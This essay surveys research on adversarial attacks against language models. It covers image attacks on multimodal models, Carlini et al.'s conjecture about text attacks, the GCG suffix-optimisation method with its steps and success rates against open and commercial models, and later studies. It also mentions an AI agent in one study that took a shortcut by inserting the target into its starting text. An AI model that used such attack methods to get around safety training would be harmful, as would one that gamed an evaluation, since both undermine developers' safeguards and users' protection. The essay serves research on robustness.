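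The images had almost no effect on models other than the one attacked, even those that shared its image encoder or language model. Optimising one image against eight models together took about as many steps as attacking one, but the image still failed on every model outside the group.

Images transferred only between closely related models. When two models started from identical parts and one received additional training data, an image made for the first raised the second's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score was about 87.5% on the model the image was made for. Attacking eight such models at once brought transfer close to the maximum. But images never transferred to a model that started from the same parts but whose makers had trained the connector separately before training everything together. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that how visual information enters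 the language model is crucial to transfer.

They also tentatively suggest that the attacks fail to transfer because there are so many possible images. A 512 by 512 image has 786,432 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows vastly more possible inputs than 20 tokens of text. Many of those images would work on the model under attack, and the optimiser may find one that depends on that model's peculiarities. If so, the large number of pixels makes white-box attacks easy but also makes the resulting images less likely to work on other models. Schaeffer et al. stress that they failed to find transferable attacks but did not prove that none exist.

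Research has since moved towards studying attackers without access to the weights. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) surveyed 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities, of which 36 assumed no access to the weights and 16 assumed full access.

Some of the newer attacks do work on commercial systems. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly altered images on ten commercial models and succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, with rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. An attack succeeded if the model described a scene chosen by the attacker instead of the one a person would see. The model didn't have to produce harmful text, so the result doesn't overturn what Schaeffer et al. found. Models that describe pictures well must interpret a picture in roughly the same way, but they need not share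 the weaknesses that lead one of them to abuse its user.

More reasoning did not reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort. A wrong description can itself be dangerous when a company uses a model to screen images. Nie and colleagues found that their alterations cut the share of unsafe pictures that GPT-5.5 caught from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share Claude Opus 4.8 caught from 65.7% to 1.0%.

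## Whether success with images implies success with text

Carlini and colleagues' image attacks worked every time, while their text attacks mostly failed on Vicuna. From these results, Carlini and colleagues drew a conjecture about models that take only text. An "improved NLP optimization attack may be able to induce harmful output", they wrote, even if developers have aligned the model. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the field that works on text.) They gave two premises, which they considered strong evidence:

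1. Language models are weak against soft tokens, such as those computed from an image.
2. Current text attacks miss solutions that researchers know to exist.

Carlini et al. make weaker and stronger versions of the claim. Their conjecture is only that a better attack "may" work, which is hard to dispute. A sentence later, they predict that stronger attacks will succeed. In the abstract, they suggest that text might even give an attacker "this same level of adversarial control" as images, which would mean success nearly every time.

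### From soft tokens to words

The image attack on MiniGPT-4 shows that Vicuna's tuning had not removed its ability to produce abuse. MiniGPT-4 contains a copy of Vicuna with its weights unchanged, and the attack made that copy produce abuse without altering them. But the attack's success doesn't show that any text would have the same effect as the soft tokens produced from the image.

A toy example shows why an attack that works with soft tokens, which can be any embedding, might not work with text. Suppose a language has four tokens, with the embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model reads one embedding and swears if it lies within 0.3 of (0.5, 0.5). An attacker who can supply any embedding can always make the model swear by choosing that point, but an attacker who has to type a token never can, because all four tokens are about 0.71 away from it.

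Longer prompts may change that. If the model averages the embeddings of a two-token prompt, (0, 0) followed by (1, 1) gives the centre of the square. But if the harmful region surrounds (2, 2), no prompt of any length can reach it, because an average of the square's corners can't lie outside the square. Real models use thousands of dimensions and combine tokens in far more complicated ways, so the toy example doesn't show which case they resemble.

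A theorem about a related technique supports the same conclusion. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) studied activation steering, in which someone with access to a model's internals adds a vector to the numbers it computes while reading text. They proved, under some assumptions about the model, that the resulting internal state almost surely matches none that a prompt could produce, because prompts can produce only countably many states in a continuous space. They warn against treating success with internal access as evidence that prompts can do the same.

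The theorem is about steering rather than images, and it rules out only exact matches between internal states. An attacker doesn't need an exact match, because different internal states can lead to the same swear word. In the same paper, a crude attack that made the reply begin with "Here" succeeded on 92.8% of harmful requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, close to steering's 99.0%.

A version of that model had gone through latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand interference with its internal states. Steering still worked on it 91% of the time, but the "Here" attack never did. This looks like the toy square, with a model that can be controlled internally but not through text. But an attack that consists of one fixed word is about as weak as an attack can be, so its failure is little evidence that better ones would fail.

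### How many prompts there are

The number of possible prompts is a better reason to expect that harmful ones exist. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens. Even if only one in 10^80 made the model produce a given phrase, about ten billion sequences would work.

This makes a harmful sequence plausible but not certain, because the true share could be zero. Among 10^90 sequences there would almost certainly be some harmful ones if they were scattered at random, but a trained network's outputs are not independent of one another. For example, a program that deleted the phrase from every reply would make all 10^90 sequences harmless. Nobody has shown that alignment training works this thoroughly, but we can't rule it out by counting sequences.

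Another, more direct way to look for a suitable prompt is to include the desired phrase and get the model to repeat it. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2024), in *Was it Slander?*, searched for any prompt that made a given output at least as probable as the original prompt had. Using a copy of the output as the prompt succeeded in 86% of cases, and a genetic algorithm raised this to 99%. Starting from random text, the same algorithm reached only 31%. However, they filtered out toxic outputs for this experiment, and a model trained to avoid abuse might not repeat it.

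### What the weakness of the attacks adds

The second premise is true of ARCA and GBDA, but it does not by itself support the conjecture. The tests with known solutions weakened the case that Vicuna was robust without providing any evidence that it was vulnerable.

Carlini et al. give better evidence in their introduction. They point out that researchers had spent a decade finding adversarial examples for almost any neural network and behaviour they tried. They also mention the handwritten jailbreaks of ChatGPT, which had already shown that harmful text inputs exist for some models and some harms. It was still unclear whether an algorithm could find them reliably.

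### The attack that came a month later

In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) presented an attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Carlini and Nasr were among the paper's six authors.

GCG still optimises for the opening of the reply. When the attacker wants help with something harmful, the target is an agreement that restates the request, such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". Zou and colleagues found it risky to target "Sure" alone, because the optimiser might produce text that instructs the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

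The search starts with 20 arbitrary tokens. At each of 500 steps, GCG uses gradients to shortlist 256 promising replacements for every token, tries 512 randomly chosen swaps from these, and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss. AutoPrompt, a similar attack from 2020, chooses one position in advance at each step and tries swaps only there, a small difference that turned out to matter a great deal.

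Zou et al. tested whether each attack could make a model output an exact harmful string and, separately, whether it could make the model attempt a harmful request.

| Attack | Exact string, Vicuna-7B | Exact string, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Request, Vicuna-7B | Request, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |

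The strings in the full collection averaged 16 tokens, whereas ARCA had reached only 8% on Vicuna with targets of one to three tokens. The comparison isn't exact, because Zou and colleagues did not run ARCA, and their attacker wrote the whole user message with no earlier conversation before it. Still, these results confirm the conjecture as Carlini et al. worded it. LLaMA-2-Chat had gone through RLHF, so the success did not depend on Vicuna's light alignment. However, GCG fell short of the image attacks' 100%, by a wide margin on LLaMA-2.

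The results for requests make it less clear why the attack worked. AutoPrompt, which was three years old, succeeded on 95% of requests to Vicuna, so much of the success against that model seems to have come from asking for agreement instead of an exact string and from using a looser standard for success. Better search mattered more on LLaMA-2. When Zou et al. optimised a single suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones, GCG's suffix worked 84% of the time and AutoPrompt's 35%.

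Some of the optimised text was also partly readable. One suffix contained the words "please reiterate the first sentence by putting Sure", which is roughly an instruction to produce the output the attack was optimised for. The noise in an adversarial image usually has no such meaning. GCG may sometimes succeed by finding a good instruction rather than words that imitate a harmful soft token. If so, its success confirms the conjecture but not the argument from images.

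Zou et al. then tested commercial models with suffixes they had optimised on open ones. The best success rates in their table were 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on Google's PaLM-2, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. These rates count a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked, which favours the attack. But without an attack, GPT-4 complied with only 8.0% of the requests and each of the other three with less than 2%.

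Text attacks transferred to other models much better than image attacks later did. Zou et al. suggest that the suffixes worked well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's replies. They also suspect that a filter in Claude's chat interface blocked some attacks before they reached the model.

### Whether a later attack passed the test

Carlini and colleagues had written that a reliable attack should "at a minimum, pass our tests", which used cases with known solutions. GCG's main experiments did not include those tests. The slides of Carlini's 2023 talk, which present both papers as one story, chart test results only for the two older attacks. They show GCG on Vicuna and LLaMA-2-Chat, where nobody knows how many solutions exist. GCG's success rates show that it can break models, but they don't measure how often it misses a prompt that would work.

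Two later experiments come close to answering this. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the exact input behind a model's output. A new method recovered 79.5% of random inputs of up to ten tokens, about four times as many as the next best method in a comparison that included GCG and ARCA. But this task is stricter than the one Carlini et al. set, since a different input that gave the same output would count as a failure.

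*Claudini* (2026) compared 33 published attacks on a more closely related task. The attacker could use 15 tokens to make a model output ten random ones. A solution should exist, because the attacker has room to include the ten tokens and ask the model to repeat them. Averaged over five models, the loss was 4.43 for GCG, 7.11 for ARCA and 11.01 for GBDA. A loss of 4.43 corresponds to a probability of about 1%, so GCG typically fell well short of producing the target. ARCA had a lower loss than GCG on two of the five models.

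*Claudini* then used AI agents to write new attacks, mostly by recombining old ones. The best of these cut the average loss to 1.85. Within eight attempts, one agent, running GPT-5.5, found that it could put the target into the attack's starting text, and the researchers excluded this as a shortcut.

The new attacks also did better against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model its developers had trained to resist instructions planted by third parties. The attacks aimed to make it print "Hacked". The best older attack succeeded 82% of the time after extensive tuning, while the best new ones succeeded 100% of the time. Nearly three years after Carlini et al. warned about weak attacks, established methods still failed to find some prompts that worked.

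### Models that GCG rarely breaks

GCG is less effective against well-aligned models than its first results suggest. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) ran it on a range of open models for up to 24 hours per attempt. They searched for a single suffix that would work on 25 harmful requests, and measured how much it raised the share of harmful replies.

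After 100 optimisation steps, suffixes raised the share of harmful replies by at least 40 percentage points on models that had learned good behaviour by imitating examples, such as Vicuna. They did not raise it on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which had also been trained on human preferences. Suffixes optimised directly on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat raised its share by only 4.0 points on average, and suffixes made on other models had almost no effect on any of the six preference-trained models.

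This could mean that preference training makes models robust, or that GCG is too weak to break them. Unlike the first experiments on Vicuna, the study has a control. The same attack with the same settings worked on many other models, some of which refused harmful requests about as reliably when not under attack. The difference in results must therefore have something to do with the models.

But the control shows only that GCG finds suffixes when they are easy to find. Two of the three runs on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat had produced no harmful replies when time ran out, and a longer or better search might have done more. Meade and colleagues stress that they are not ruling out a transferable suffix. In their experiments, preference training also did not always slow GCG, which broke a small preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters as fast as one trained on examples alone.

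Results for GCG also vary a lot between research groups. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists five published success rates on LLaMA-2-7B for the same set of requests, ranging from 23.7% to 88%. So a low success rate from a single group is poor evidence that the model is robust.

I think the study is best read as evidence that preference training makes harmful suffixes much harder for GCG to find. The suffixes may also be rarer, but we can't conclude that from a failed search, just as we couldn't from ARCA's failures on Vicuna.

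### Easier to defend, harder to evaluate

In answer to a question after the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini agreed that text might be easier to defend than images, because it gives an attacker far fewer options. But he thought that evaluating a defence would be much harder for text. He said he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, and doubted that anyone knew how to do the same for a language model.

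Later work supports his worry about evaluation. Nasr and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, broke most of twelve published defences for language models more than 90% of the time by adapting their attacks to each one. But they called gradient-based searches over text "still unreliable", and generally recommended methods that work with text directly, such as having a language model propose and revise prompts, or asking people to write them. So by 2025, some of the researchers who had made the original conjecture no longer expected the most dependable text attacks to resemble the image attacks that had inspired it.
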